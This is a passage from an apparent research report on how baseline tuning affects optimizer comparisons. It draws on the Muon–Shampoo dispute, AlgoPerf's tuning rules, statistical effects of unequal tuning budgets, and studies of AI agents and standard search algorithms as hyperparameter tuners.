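Xu and colleagues report that the ten baseline runs averaged 3.27866, with a standard deviation of 0.00134. The standard error is therefore about 0.0004, which puts the average about three standard errors below the target of 3.28. This is good evidence that the settings reach the target in 3,250 steps, but the margin is small. When Hu and colleagues trained a tuned Muon baseline with eight seeds, it did not meet the contest's standard within 3,250 steps.

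### What each side had missed

Anil's result fits the idea that an advocate finds what a proposer overlooks. He knew Shampoo well, and a 725-step improvement is large for one day's work. We can't tell from this case how much of it came from knowledge and how much from effort, because nobody gave a neutral tuner the same time and computers. Even a tuner without a rival's bias can judge an unfamiliar optimizer too early. Prime Intellect saw its AI agents drop promising optimizers, including Shampoo, without first retuning basics such as the learning rate.

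Jordan knew Muon at least as well as Anil knew Shampoo, yet his tuning missed a gain of at least 75 steps. Most of that gain came from the settings for AdamW, which trains the parts of the model that Muon doesn't. In the tuned configuration that Xu and colleagues describe, AdamW uses a peak learning rate of 0.7 for the input table of token vectors, 0.004 for the output table and 0.015 for the one-dimensional parameters. The sample code in Muon's README uses 0.0003 for all of these. According to the README, users need to tune only the learning rate and weight decay, which is reasonable advice about Muon itself but draws attention away from AdamW.

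Muon's learning rate stayed at 0.025 from the better of the two April baselines to the tuned configuration, although the weight decay rose from 0.0125 to 0.05. "Muon" got faster largely because someone had tuned its AdamW settings, so the benchmark was comparing whole recipes.

This leaves some doubt about Muon's renewed lead of 125 steps. If Anil's recipe also used AdamW for the token tables, Mishchenko's settings might have helped Shampoo too and narrowed that lead. A judge would want to rerun Shampoo with the new auxiliary settings before announcing a winner. The longer warm-up in the earlier example raised the same problem, but here the discovery was public and the other side was free to use it.

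### Where tuning ends

One of Jordan's two objections to Anil's result was that it compared Shampoo with an outdated Muon run. This matters a good deal on a benchmark where the reference keeps changing. Muon's April baselines took 3,600 and 3,500 steps. A Shampoo run of 3,375 steps beats the faster of these by 125 but loses to Muon's current 3,325 by 50. Jordan was right to insist on the current figure, but his objection doesn't affect Anil's main complaint, because Shampoo had improved by 725 steps regardless of which Muon run it was compared with.

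Jordan's other objection was harder to settle. Anil had switched on a stability option that the software's documentation did not mention, and Jordan argued that this went beyond ordinary tuning. Such options can greatly affect Shampoo because its formula raises the tables L and R to a negative power, which amounts to dividing by them. A direction with almost no gradient history contributes a number close to zero, and dividing by that number can produce an enormous update and ruin the run. Shampoo software therefore contains safeguards, and a better safeguard may allow a learning rate that would otherwise fail.

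Jordan's position has some merit. People read optimizer comparisons partly to decide which one to use, and even a user who reads the documentation carefully won't find the flag. A score that depends on it shows what Shampoo can do when used by someone who helped build it. If advocates may use anything they know, the baseline's score will depend on what its most knowledgeable supporter can achieve with it.

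But an advocate is supposed to find poorly documented options, because the true margin depends on the old method's best score, whichever option produces it. It would be different if Anil had taken the option from Muon or written it during the dispute. If the flag was already in the released package, the publication-date rule suggested earlier would permit it. Anil has the better argument about whether Muon's advantage is real. Jordan's point is a reason to disclose the flag, and a judge could ask for one run with it and one without, so that users can see how much the result depends on it.

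Anil's first version, with its changes to the software, is more doubtful. Some code changes only fix a bug. Others produce a different algorithm, and Shampoo has so many published variants that the boundary is unclear even to specialists. One-sided Shampoo, for instance, saves memory by keeping only the row table or only the column table. The 2020 work on making Shampoo practical for large models, which Anil co-wrote, already used it for some layers. According to *Do Pretraining Optimizer Gains Transfer to KL Distillation?*, dropping one table also discards information about directions, so the result is more than a memory-saving implementation of the original. Two groups independently developed the one-sided method in 2025, and *Efficient Preconditioned Optimization Methods with Frequent Directions* (2026) lists it under a separate name, ASGO. An advocate who switched from two tables to one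 could therefore cite sources for calling the change a memory setting, a variant from 2020 or a new optimizer from 2025.

There is also no pure Shampoo that the rules could use as a standard. *Purifying Shampoo* (Eschenhagen, Defazio and colleagues, 2025) examines the heuristics that people add to the textbook method to make it work at scale. One of these is grafting, which takes the direction of each layer's update from Shampoo and its size from another optimizer, such as Adam. The version of Shampoo that won AlgoPerf, a contest that gave every entrant the same number of tuning trials, relied on such additions. Few practitioners would choose a version without any of them.

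The figure for Adam in Jordan's comparison raises the same question. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) takes its Track 3 results from the public logs, in which plain AdamW needs 5,625 steps. The entry at 4,875 is Adam with Hyperball, the paper's own addition, which holds the size of each weight matrix and of each update constant. If Jordan's 4,875 came from this entry, he allowed a change to Adam's update rule that goes well beyond a flag. That may have been generous and sensible, but by the same standard Anil could have kept his modifications.

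The winner can depend on which methods the rules admit. SOAP, a descendant of Shampoo, runs Adam along the directions determined by Shampoo's tables. In the comparison by Wen and colleagues, a version of SOAP combined with Hyperball reached the target in 3,125 steps, fewer than any Muon variant they list and 125 fewer than Mishchenko's tuned Muon. The Shampoo side would have won if it could have entered the best published method in Shampoo's family, but the rules required Shampoo itself, which lost or tied. The fastest recipes have since mixed the two families. The leaderboard record that Hu and colleagues took as a starting point in August combined SOAP with Muon and needed 2,690 steps, which they reduced to 2,635 by changing the momentum.

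### Twenty months against a day

Others following the exchange pointed out that the benchmark had developed around Muon, while Anil had spent about a day on Shampoo. By June 2026, contestants had indeed been working with Muon for 20 months. It entered the main speed race on 4 October 2024, when it helped cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Track 3 is much newer, but Muon is its reference optimizer and, according to Prime Intellect, the starting point for most entries.

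Part of this head start consists of better settings for Muon, which an advocate of Shampoo can hope to match by tuning. The rest may come from the model's design. After Muon arrived, contestants in the speed race changed the network many times and kept the changes that trained well with Muon. To the extent that Track 3 uses a model descended from those networks, its design may suit Muon better than Shampoo. Anil could not have corrected for this by running more trials, because the rules fix the model. Ruling it out would require repeating the comparison on a model that neither side had helped to shape.

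The imbalance makes Anil's result more impressive, but it doesn't prove that Shampoo would win with equal tuning time. The largest improvements usually come on the first day of tuning. Muon shows the same pattern to a modest degree. Its step count fell from 3,600 to 3,325 between April and June, and Mishchenko's later work cut another 75.

Without a judge, there was also no rule about when to stop. Each side could respond to the other's latest score, so whoever moved last had an advantage. Anil's work ended at about the point where he could claim a tie. Avoiding a loss brings an advocate credit, much as winning does, and leaves little reason to continue, although he may just have run out of time. The two rounds of retuning saved 725 steps and then 75, which suggests that the scores were settling, but two rounds are too few to be sure. A judge could keep the rounds going until neither side's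 latest tuning moves the margin by more than a set amount.

### The effect on later papers

In October, after the argument was over, Xu and colleagues used Mishchenko's public runs as their baseline for Track 3. Their new optimizer saved 50 steps, or 1.5%. Against the better April baseline of 3,500 steps, it would have appeared to save 300 steps, or 8.6%. They got the more accurate figure without extra work on the baseline, because it had already been tuned during the earlier rivalry.

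Xu and colleagues' other experiments had no baseline tuned by a rival. To train a model with 1.3 billion weights, they ran Muon with settings from another paper, including a learning rate of 0.0003. For their own method they searched over learning rates, momentum, weight decay and several other settings, and chose a learning rate of 0.03. Their method finished with a loss of 2.777 against Muon's 2.903. That gap of 0.126 is far larger than anything on Track 3, where Hu and colleagues' five changes to Muon lowered the final loss by 0.011. The experiments differ in model, data and length, and the two optimizers may scale their updates differently, so the comparison proves nothing by itself. Still, the new method's lead was much smaller where a rival had tuned the baseline.

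A strong baseline also changes what other researchers can test. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* started its AI agents from the official tuned Muon settings so that they could not make easy gains by fixing an undertuned baseline. The precaution was sound, but tuned settings can still leave room for improvement. Mishchenko saved 75 steps, mainly by changing AdamW's settings, which is more than Xu and colleagues gained with a new algorithm.

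AdamW got no such attention. *Leaderboard* lists plain AdamW at 5,625 steps in April, and Wen and colleagues give the same figure in June, still from a single run. Over the same period Muon improved from 3,600 steps to 3,325, and then to 3,250, so its apparent speedup over AdamW rose from 1.56 times to 1.73 times. In the careful re-tests by Wen, Hall and colleagues, Muon and similar optimizers were roughly 30% faster than AdamW on small models and about 10% faster on larger ones. Differences in set-up may explain part of the discrepancy, but an undertuned AdamW would also produce it. Shampoo had a volunteer because someone who had worked on it noticed the result and was bothered by it. If a baseline has no such person, a judge would have to appoint someone to tune it.

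## AlgoPerf and independent optimizer tests: an organizer sets the tuning budgets

In the Muon dispute, nobody had agreed how much tuning each side could do. In AlgoPerf, the contest that a version of Shampoo won, the organizers set that limit before anyone enters and run every entry's tuning trials themselves. A working group at MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, designed the contest. Both people who retuned an optimizer in June 2026 had taken part in AlgoPerf. Rohan Anil co-wrote its design paper, and Konstantin Mishchenko was on a team that entered the first competition.

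### How AlgoPerf works

An entry is a complete procedure for training neural networks, and its score depends on how quickly it reaches a target level of accuracy. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the first competition, which used eight training tasks, or workloads, including reconstructing MRI scans, classifying images, recognizing speech and translating text. Entrants could change the optimizer, its settings, the batch size and the order of the data, but not the model. The competition measured elapsed real time, and every run used the same type of machine, with eight NVIDIA V100 chips. Scoring by time doesn't favor an optimizer that takes few but slow steps, as Shampoo does.

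A shared target matters because researchers tune for different goals. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, the organizers used AdamW to train an image classifier on two schedules, of 186,666 and 233,333 steps. The median error was 22.7% on the short schedule and 22.6% on the long one. If an older paper had used the long schedule to get the lowest error regardless of training time, a newcomer could nearly match its result in 20% fewer steps without changing the algorithm.

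To set the targets, the organizers gave each of four standard algorithms 200 tuning trials on each workload. They reran the best configuration 20 times with different seeds and used the median result, so the target wouldn't depend on one lucky run.

Entrants choose between two rulesets. Under external tuning, they supply either a search space, which is a range of values for each hyperparameter, or a list of five configurations, and must use the same one for every workload. The organizers run five trials per workload and count the one that reaches the target fastest. They do this with five sets of seeds and take the median, so each workload needs 25 runs. The original design allowed 20 trials, but the organizers reduced this to five before the submission deadline, partly to save computing and partly to make it harder to fit an entry to these particular workloads.

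Under self-tuning, an entry gets a single trial. It can use one fixed configuration for every workload or adjust its settings during training, but time spent adjusting counts toward its training time. In the first competition, self-tuning entries had three times as long to reach the target.

The organizers also supplied the baseline. They had written search spaces for eight popular optimizers and run tens of thousands of trials. NAdamW, a version of AdamW with a different form of momentum, did well on every workload and became their provisional state of the art. They used it as the baseline under both rulesets, with settings tuned separately for each.

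Under this arrangement, the people proposing new methods don't control the baseline, but the organizers were not strictly neutral. George Dahl, the corresponding author of the results paper, was on the teams behind three entries. Mike Rabbat, another author, was on the team that won the external-tuning contest. Fixed rules and public code limit how far organizers can favour their own entries, but don't remove the conflict of interest.

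### What beat the organizers' baseline

Ten teams entered. Distributed Shampoo, from a team at Meta, won the external-tuning track, training models about 28% faster on average than the NAdamW baseline. Five of the ten externally tuned entries scored higher than the baseline. Of the five self-tuning entries, only Schedule-Free AdamW, which uses no learning-rate schedule, beat the baseline. It was about 8% faster.

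These gains are modest compared with the twofold speedups many optimizer papers had claimed. Half the specialists who prepared an entry for external tuning couldn't beat an established method that someone else had tuned properly.

A small budget also made some targets very hard to reach. On one image-classification workload, only one externally tuned entry reached the target reliably with five trials. Standard algorithms had set that target with 200 trials each. Kasimbeg and colleagues suggest that the target may also have been hard to reach because the search spaces used to set it suited this well-studied workload unusually well.

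*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer round with 13 self-tuning entries. Schedule-Free AdamW won again. The runner-up used AdEMAMix, an optimizer that adds a slow-moving average of past gradients to AdamW. The entrants had set this average to come in gradually over 500,000 steps, but the longest workload lasted only about 113,000, so the average never had much effect and the entry was in practice a well-tuned AdamW. Another AdEMAMix entry, in which the average did take effect, finished twelfth.

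### Eleven optimizers under one procedure

Researchers can also retest optimizers without holding a contest. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen and colleagues tuned eleven optimizers, including AdamW, for language models with 0.1 billion to 1.2 billion weights. The paper promoted no new optimizer, although three of its four authors had helped create Sophia, one of the eleven. Sophia's original paper claimed a twofold speedup over AdamW, but in the retest Sophia gave no significant speedup on models with fewer than 0.5 billion weights.

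They did not fix the number of tuning trials. For each optimizer, they ran the one-setting-at-a-time search described earlier until no change lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They ran this full search on six combinations of model size and amount of data. On six more, they searched only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with scale. These were the learning rate for Muon, and the learning rate, warm-up, weight decay and batch size for AdamW. They then fitted a formula to the results to predict the best settings at 1.2 billion weights.

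They took the published AdamW recipe from GPT-3 and made it up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate. The recipe's peak learning rate was 0.0006, whereas they chose 0.008 for AdamW on their own smallest model.

Wen and colleagues defined speedup as the amount of text AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the other optimizer needs. No optimizer exceeded 1.4 against their tuned AdamW, and the speedup from Muon and SOAP shrank to about 1.1 in models with 1.2 billion weights. After the longest training runs, the largest models averaged 67.15 with AdamW and 66.98 with Muon on a set of standard test questions, so the remaining speedup had no visible benefit for these scores. The original SOAP paper was one of the few to tune AdamW separately, and its claimed speedup of 1.4 was the closest to the retest's result.

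### Retests that disagree

Wen and colleagues ranked Muon first when models trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule of thumb. SOAP and another optimizer, Kron, overtook it when the models trained on eight times as much text. Frans, Abbeel and Levine (2025), in *What Really Matters in Matrix-Whitening Optimizers?*, found SOAP ahead of Muon even at roughly 20 tokens per weight. They trained a model with 162 million weights and tuned four hyperparameters for each optimizer. SOAP matched Adam's final loss in 66% to 74% of the steps, depending on how often it updated its internal tables, while Muon needed 80% to 83%. Shampoo's final loss was 2.963, nearly the same as Muon's 2.964.

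Frans and colleagues avoided one problem in the Muon dispute, where better AdamW settings for the token tables had made "Muon" faster. They trained those tables with the same tuned Adam settings whichever optimizer they were testing. Frans, too, had a stake in the outcome, as the lead author of SPlus, which did slightly better than Muon but worse than SOAP.

SOAP leads Muon when training is measured in steps, but the two are practically tied when it is measured in time. The lower-compute version of SOAP took 1.2 times as long per step as Adam, and Muon took 1.07 times as long. After accounting for the number of steps each needed, SOAP would take 85% to 89% of Adam's time and Muon 86% to 89%.

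The shrinking speedup on larger models is also in doubt. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, a December 2025 paper, reports a steady speedup of about 1.4 times for Muon, SOAP and Shampoo from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. The steady speedup required a particular rule for adjusting the learning rate and weight decay as models grow. With a simpler rule that works well for AdamW, Muon's speedup at 1.4 billion weights fell below 1.1 times.

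Poor tuning of Muon could therefore produce the same shrinkage that Wen and colleagues saw. At 1.2 billion weights, they checked AdamW's predicted settings with a full search, and the loss was within 0.003 of the best they found. They describe no matching check for Muon, so they may have undertuned it despite their care over the baseline. If Muon's predicted settings were worse than AdamW's, the measured margin was too small. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) also gives larger speedups over AdamW, 1.4 to 1.7 for Muon and mostly 1.3 to 1.7 for SOAP.

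### How a tuning budget creates a margin

In *Show Your Work* (2019), Dodge and colleagues recommended that papers report the best score a tuner can expect at each budget, instead of a single final score. Suppose a tuner tries n random configurations and keeps the best. Let F(x) be the chance that one trial scores x or less. The best score is x or less only if all n trials are, so

probability that the best score is at most x = F(x)ⁿ.

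As n grows, this probability falls and the best score tends to rise, although the method itself hasn't changed.

Take a method whose scores fall evenly between 60 and 80. On average, n random scores divide that range into n + 1 equal gaps, and the highest score has one gap above it. Therefore

expected best score = 60 + 20 × n/(n + 1).

| Trials | Expected best score | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
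| 1 | 70 | 10 |
| 4 | 76 | 4 |
| 9 | 78 | 2 |
| 19 | 79 | 1 |
| 49 | 79.6 | 0.4 |

If the baseline gets one trial and an equally good new method gets 49, the new method's expected margin is 79.6 − 70 = 9.6 points, all of it from the unequal budgets. With nine trials each, both have an expected score of 78, so the expected margin is zero.

The first few trials matter most, since going from one trial to nine adds eight points and going from nine to 49 adds only 1.6. A judge with spare computing time should therefore use it on whichever side has had less tuning.

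Equal numbers of trials give neither method an advantage in this example because both have the same spread of scores. The AlgoPerf organizers showed what can happen when the spreads differ by comparing AdamW with itself. They wrote two search spaces for it, a narrow one and a wide one that contained the narrow one. With 20 trials from each, AdamW did better with the narrow space on all eight workloads. On one image-classification workload, its median error was 22.0% with the narrow space and 23.6% with the wide one. A researcher who had tuned the AdamW baseline in the wide space could have reported a 1.6-point improvement just by searching the narrow space instead.

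### Ways to divide the budget

Any rule for dividing the budget suits some methods better than others.

| Rule | Whom it tends to favour |
|---|---|
| Equal trials | Methods with few sensitive settings, and methods that are slow to run |
| Equal computing time | Methods that are quick to run |
| Equal working hours | Experts, and teams with many computers |
| Tune until gains level off | Methods that need a long search |
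| Ignore tuning from earlier years | Established methods with good defaults |

Giving every optimizer the same number of trials can favor those with fewer settings to tune. Suppose a configuration works only if every setting falls in the better half of its range. With two settings, a quarter of random configurations work, and 20 trials have a 99.7% chance of including at least one. With eight settings, only one configuration in 256 works, and the chance drops to 7.5%.

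In real methods, some settings hardly matter. In their 2026 tests, Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 configurations of each of four optimizers on nine workloads. One of the optimizers, DiLoCo, wraps AdamW in a second, slower loop of updates. They scored speed as a workload's time limit divided by the time a run took to reach the target, so higher is better. For some runs that missed the target, they projected when the run would have reached it. They counted a configuration as a failure if its average score was 0.2 or lower.

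| | Settings tuned | Configurations that failed | Best score with one configuration for all workloads | Best score with a separate configuration for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 4 | 1% | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| NAdamW | 3 | 70% | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Muon | 5 | 71% | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 85% | 0.58 | 1.40 |

AdEMAMix, with the most settings, failed most often. But DiLoCo had one more setting than NAdamW and almost never failed, so a judge can't set a fair budget just by counting settings. The leader also changes with the budget, so the organizer's choice of budget may determine the winner. DiLoCo has the highest expected score with five trials or fewer, and NAdamW and Muon overtake it as the number of trials grows. After all 100 trials, NAdamW leads if one configuration has to serve every workload, while Muon leads by a wide margin if each workload can have its own.

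Equal numbers of trials can also take very unequal amounts of computing. In the test by Frans and colleagues, the more thorough version of SOAP took 3.1 times as long per run as Adam. With equal computing time, 31 runs of Adam would be matched by only ten of SOAP. If both methods had scores spread evenly from 60 to 80, the expected best score would be 79.4 for Adam and 78.2 for SOAP, a 1.2-point lead due only to Adam's extra runs. Equal computing time is a reasonable rule for deciding which method a user with limited computing should choose, but it is less suitable for finding out which one has the higher best score.

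Giving both sides equal working hours favors the one that knows the software better. Anil needed about a day to get Shampoo to 725 steps, and someone new to the software might have spent that day getting it to run. How much a team can do in an hour also depends on its equipment, since a team with 50 machines can try 50 configurations while another team tries one. Hours are even harder to equate when one side is an AI agent and the other is a human researcher.

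Tuning until gains level off, as Wen and colleagues did, comes closest to what the measured margin requires, because it aims to bring each optimizer close to its best result, rather than to give both equal effort. It takes a lot of compute, and nobody knows how much in advance. It can also stop too soon. A higher learning rate might help only with a longer warm-up, and a search that changes one setting at a time would reject both changes. Gains below the stopping threshold may also add up. If an optimizer had eight settings and the search passed over a gain of just under 0.003 on each, the total could approach 0.024, which is more than the 0.018 that separated Muon from Adam in the test by Frans and colleagues.

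Tuning from earlier years is the hardest kind to count. AlgoPerf lets entrants build in a default configuration, however much searching it took to find, if they use it on every workload. They are not allowed to store the best settings for each workload and look them up. A new user of NAdamW benefits from similar earlier work, because *Training neural networks faster with minimal tuning using pre-computed lists of hyperparameters* (2025) supplies ready-made settings for it. This is an advantage for anyone choosing an optimizer today, but it is little evidence of whether NAdamW's update rule is better than that of a newer method, for which nobody has yet made such a list.

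The AlgoPerf organizers did not try to measure this past effort. They argued that such effort does no harm if the resulting settings also work on new problems. To test this, they froze the entries and then drew modified workloads at random, such as a network with a different activation function, so that entrants couldn't tune for them exactly. An entry that couldn't train the modified version quickly enough lost its score on the original. But the modified workloads barely changed the ranking, and the organizers later recommended replacing them with one or two additional ordinary workloads.

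### When more tuning misleads

More trials normally reduce the shortfall, but they can increase it when validation scores are noisy, because the tuner may replace a good configuration with a worse one that happened to score well. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this overtuning and measure it as the gap in test error between the tuner's final choice and the best configuration it had ranked first at any earlier point.

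A reanalysis of records from seven large tuning studies found no overtuning in about 60% of runs. In about 10%, overtuning was severe, meaning the tuner finished with a worse configuration than it started with. Both figures exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning improved the test score by less than 0.001, because those runs had almost no progress to lose.

The risk of overtuning depends on the data. In one of the studies, using 5,000 examples instead of 500 cut the odds of overtuning by nearly half. Averaging over repeated splits also helped. Longer tuning raised the odds, though with diminishing effect. Some of the seven studies showed almost no overtuning. A baseline advocate working with a few hundred examples therefore has much more reason to worry about it than one training a language model on billions of tokens.

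Noise also inflates the winning validation score, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose every configuration has a true score of 70, but noise spreads the measured scores uniformly between 68 and 72. By the best-of-n formula, the winning score averages 70 with one trial, 71.6 with nine and 71.9 with 49.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in prompt tuning, which searches for instructions that help a language model answer questions. It tested 11 models on mathematics and law questions, with two tuning methods and four budgets. Reporting the highest score overstated performance by 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points on average, depending on the subject and tuning method. The average overstatement was 5.2 points for the worst combination of subject, method and budget.

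These figures probably exaggerate the winner's curse. Zhang and colleagues' reference score comes from a rule that picks a shortlisted prompt at random, slightly favoring better ones. A prompt that scores five points higher is only about 5% more likely to be picked, so the reference score is close to the shortlist's average. Part of the gap is therefore a real difference between the best prompt and an average one.

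A judge who retests both entries on fresh data removes the winner's curse from the reported scores but can't undo overtuning, because tuning has already discarded the better configuration. AlgoPerf's original design selected the fastest trial on validation data and then timed it on separate test data. The first competition dropped the test data to simplify scoring, so the winner's curse may slightly bias its results. Repeating each tuning run with five sets of seeds and taking the median limits this bias.

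### A neutral tuner or an opponent

A neutral tuner has no reason to exaggerate either score or to hide a discovery that would help the other method. One person or team can apply the same procedure to both sides, as Wen et al. and Frans et al. did, and the judge doesn't need a payment rule to make the two sides compete. An organizer can also produce a strong baseline, as AlgoPerf did with NAdamW, which beat most of the entries prepared against it.

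The AlgoPerf organizers nevertheless preferred a contest. One of their reasons was a 2021 comparison of fifteen optimizers by Schmidt and colleagues, who chose the search spaces themselves based on the original papers. According to the organizers, Schmidt and colleagues wanted to represent each method fairly but did not necessarily try to get the best results from it, as its inventors might have in a competition. Supporters of a losing method can then blame the set-up, and the organizers accept that such complaints are often justified.

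Shampoo's history in AlgoPerf gives this objection some support. The organizers wrote a search space for Distributed Shampoo in 2023 but chose NAdamW as their provisional state of the art. In the competition, Meta's team submitted its own list of five Shampoo configurations and trained 28% faster than NAdamW. A lack of expertise among the organizers can't fully explain the difference, because Anil was one of them. Motivation alone can't explain it either, because Meta had written a new, faster implementation and the number of trials had changed.

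Schedule-Free AdamW is a clearer example of a problem that a neutral tuner would not have found by trying more learning rates. It trains with one set of weights and tests with another, which is a running average. In the first competition, the statistics that some networks keep for rescaling their internal signals came from the training weights and didn't match the averaged ones. The 2026 version recalculates these statistics for the averaged weights. This stabilized training on the workload where the original had stalled, although it still missed the target. Kasimbeg and colleagues credit Aaron Defazio, who led the work on Schedule-Free AdamW, with contributing to important fixes in the benchmark.

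AlgoPerf's external-tuning rules already combine the two approaches for new methods. Entrants, who know their method and want it to win, choose the search space, and the organizers run the trials. The organizers do both for the baseline. A neutral judge could instead let an advocate for the baseline choose its search space and still run every trial.

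## AI agents as baseline tuners: do they find the best configuration?

An AI agent that serves as baseline advocate must be good at tuning as well as motivated. The obvious alternative is standard search software, which costs little, needs no reward and favours neither side. An agent is worth appointing only if it finds better configurations than that software would, or searches options the software can't, such as a package's undocumented ones.

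### Language models against standard search

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on autoresearch, a public project by Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits the training code of a language model with about 50 million weights. Each trial trains the model for five minutes. The score is the number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. The starting configuration scores about 0.991. A program extracted 14 hyperparameters from the code, including the model's depth, the batch size and four learning rates, and the researchers set a range for each. Every method got 24 hours of training time on one GPU, with three seeds. This limit excluded the time language models took to produce suggestions.

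Two of the standard algorithms were TPE and CMA-ES. TPE, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, divides the configurations it has tried into a good group and the rest. It then proposes values that are common in the good group and rare in the rest. CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, samples configurations from a distribution around a central one. It then moves the centre towards those that scored better and stretches the distribution in directions that have improved scores.

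The simplest language-model agent read the history of trials and suggested values for the 14 settings. Another could freely rewrite the training code. The researchers also built a hybrid, Centaur, in which a language model and CMA-ES share the search. The last column below shows each method's gain over the starting score as a fraction of the largest gain in the study.

| Method | What it could change | Average best score | Share of largest gain |
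|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 100% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 83% |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Training code | 0.9770 | 82% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 73% |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Training code | 0.9814 | 56% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 22% |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 4% |

The agent restricted to the 14 settings barely improved on the starting configuration and did worse than random search. Its steps were too small, with consecutive configurations about seven times closer together than TPE's. LLAMBO, an older method that asks a language model to predict how configurations will score, took steps that were too large. It ran out of memory in 48% of its trials, not far below the 56% for random search, even though the model had a record of every earlier crash.

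Ferreira and colleagues conclude that avoiding crashes matters more than trying varied configurations, but their own results don't quite fit this. The timid agent crashed in only 1% of trials and finished last, while SMAC, another standard algorithm, crashed in 36% and still beat CMA-ES. A tuner apparently has to take large steps and also keep track of which ones failed.

The researchers tested the version with 14 settings only with small models, so its results are weak evidence about stronger agents. They used Claude Opus 4.6 only as a code editor and in Centaur. As a code editor, it effectively tied with TPE, since the difference of 0.0002 is about a tenth of the variation between seeds. But it could also change the model's architecture, which a judge would probably not let a baseline advocate do.

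### Giving the agent a search algorithm

In Centaur, CMA-ES proposes every configuration. On 30% of trials, the language model is given the proposal, the current centre and shape of the search distribution, the five best configurations and the last 20 results. It can replace the proposal, and nearly always did. CMA-ES then learns from the result as if it had proposed the configuration itself. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61 and long-range attention in every layer. The language model changed the batch size to 64, which suits the hardware better, and the attention to short-range, which needs less memory. The result was the best so far in that run.

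The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm keeps track of the search and the language model contributes knowledge about training. The claim about the algorithm has good support. When the 27-billion-weight model controlled 80% of trials instead of 30%, the score worsened to 0.9902, almost as bad as its score without CMA-ES.

The language model's contribution is harder to judge. In the run that Ferreira and colleagues examined closely, it accounted for 32% of the trials but only 25% of the improvements. A model with 0.8 billion weights helped as much as one with 27 billion, though Opus 4.6 did better than either. Part of the benefit may come from occasionally pushing CMA-ES out of a poor region. Without help, CMA-ES reached 0.9741 in its best run but only 0.9829 in its worst. Replacing the language model's changes in Centaur with random ones would help show how much of the benefit depends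 on the model's choices.

Results with a newer model suggest that the agent should control the search software directly. In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a tool for Bayesian optimization. The tool predicts the scores of untried configurations, estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and suggests what to try next. The agent, called Sara, can follow the suggestion, override it or narrow the search.

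On artificial test functions with no description of what the settings meant, Sara did about as well as Ax, a standard Bayesian optimization package. LLAMBO and Centaur, using the same language model, did much worse and sometimes lost to random sampling. When tuning neural networks with a description of the training setup, Sara and LLAMBO started strongly, but they and Ax finished with very similar scores. Knowledge of machine learning therefore sped up the early search more than it improved the final configuration. An advocate with 20 trials would benefit from that head start, but one with several hundred might gain little over Ax.

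### How much of an agent's gain tuning can match

*Automating ML for Science*, by Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), tests how far agents can improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks. With eight GPUs and 12 hours per benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 improved the scores by 10.4% on average. On six of the benchmarks, the researchers also ran the same agent with the same budget but allowed it only to search hyperparameters, using random search and TPE. The agent could not change the architecture or the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes.

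| Benchmark | Unrestricted gain, average of four runs | Gain from tuning only | Share matched by tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT (astronomical events) | 0.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| DART-Eval (DNA activity) | 6.1% | 2.7% | 44% |
| TIDMAD (dark-matter signals) | 7.5% | 3.5% | 47% |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | 11.6% | 1.4% | 12% |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | 45.9% | 4.3% | 9% |
| PFDelta (power grids) | 47.9% | 4.6% | 10% |

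Tuning the baseline matters most when the claimed advance is small. If the published model is the baseline and the agent's version is the method under test, the tuning-only result is what a competent advocate for the baseline might have achieved. On TIDMAD, that tuning would have cut the margin from 7.5% of the original score to 4.0%. On Mars-Bench, it would have cut the margin only from 45.9% to 41.6%.

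CheMixHub, Mars-Bench and PFDelta had already searched over hyperparameters, while DART-Eval and TIDMAD had used fixed values. That seems to explain why tuning matched a smaller share of the gain on the first three. But tuning improved the Mars-Bench and PFDelta baselines by a larger percentage than the two untuned ones. The benchmarks use different metrics, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Even so, a judge shouldn't assume that a baseline has little left to gain just because its paper reports a search.

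The share of the gain an advocate could match also depends on what the rules let it change. Much of the gain on Mars-Bench came from stronger published components. For one task, the agent replaced the RetinaNet detector with Faster R-CNN, an older design, and the accuracy score rose from 16.5 to 30.4. An advocate allowed to enter any published method could have made the same replacement and removed a large part of the margin without any tuning.

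Li (2026) found a similar difference between architecture and settings. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* analyses experiments in which two agents designed systems to detect collisions in dashcam video. Architecture explained 94% of the variation in scores and hyperparameters explained 6%, but architecture's share is larger because some of the architectures were very poor. The analysis doesn't show how much the best architecture could have improved with more tuning.

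Three sets of extra instructions raised Opus's average gain from 10.4% to 20.1% in Zhong and colleagues' study of AI agents. One set forbids the agent to tune the baseline, reimplement it or run it with more seeds. The researchers did not measure this rule's effect separately, but it is reasonable for a proposer with limited time, and it is a practical reason to put a different agent in charge of the baseline.

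### What agents do with a large budget

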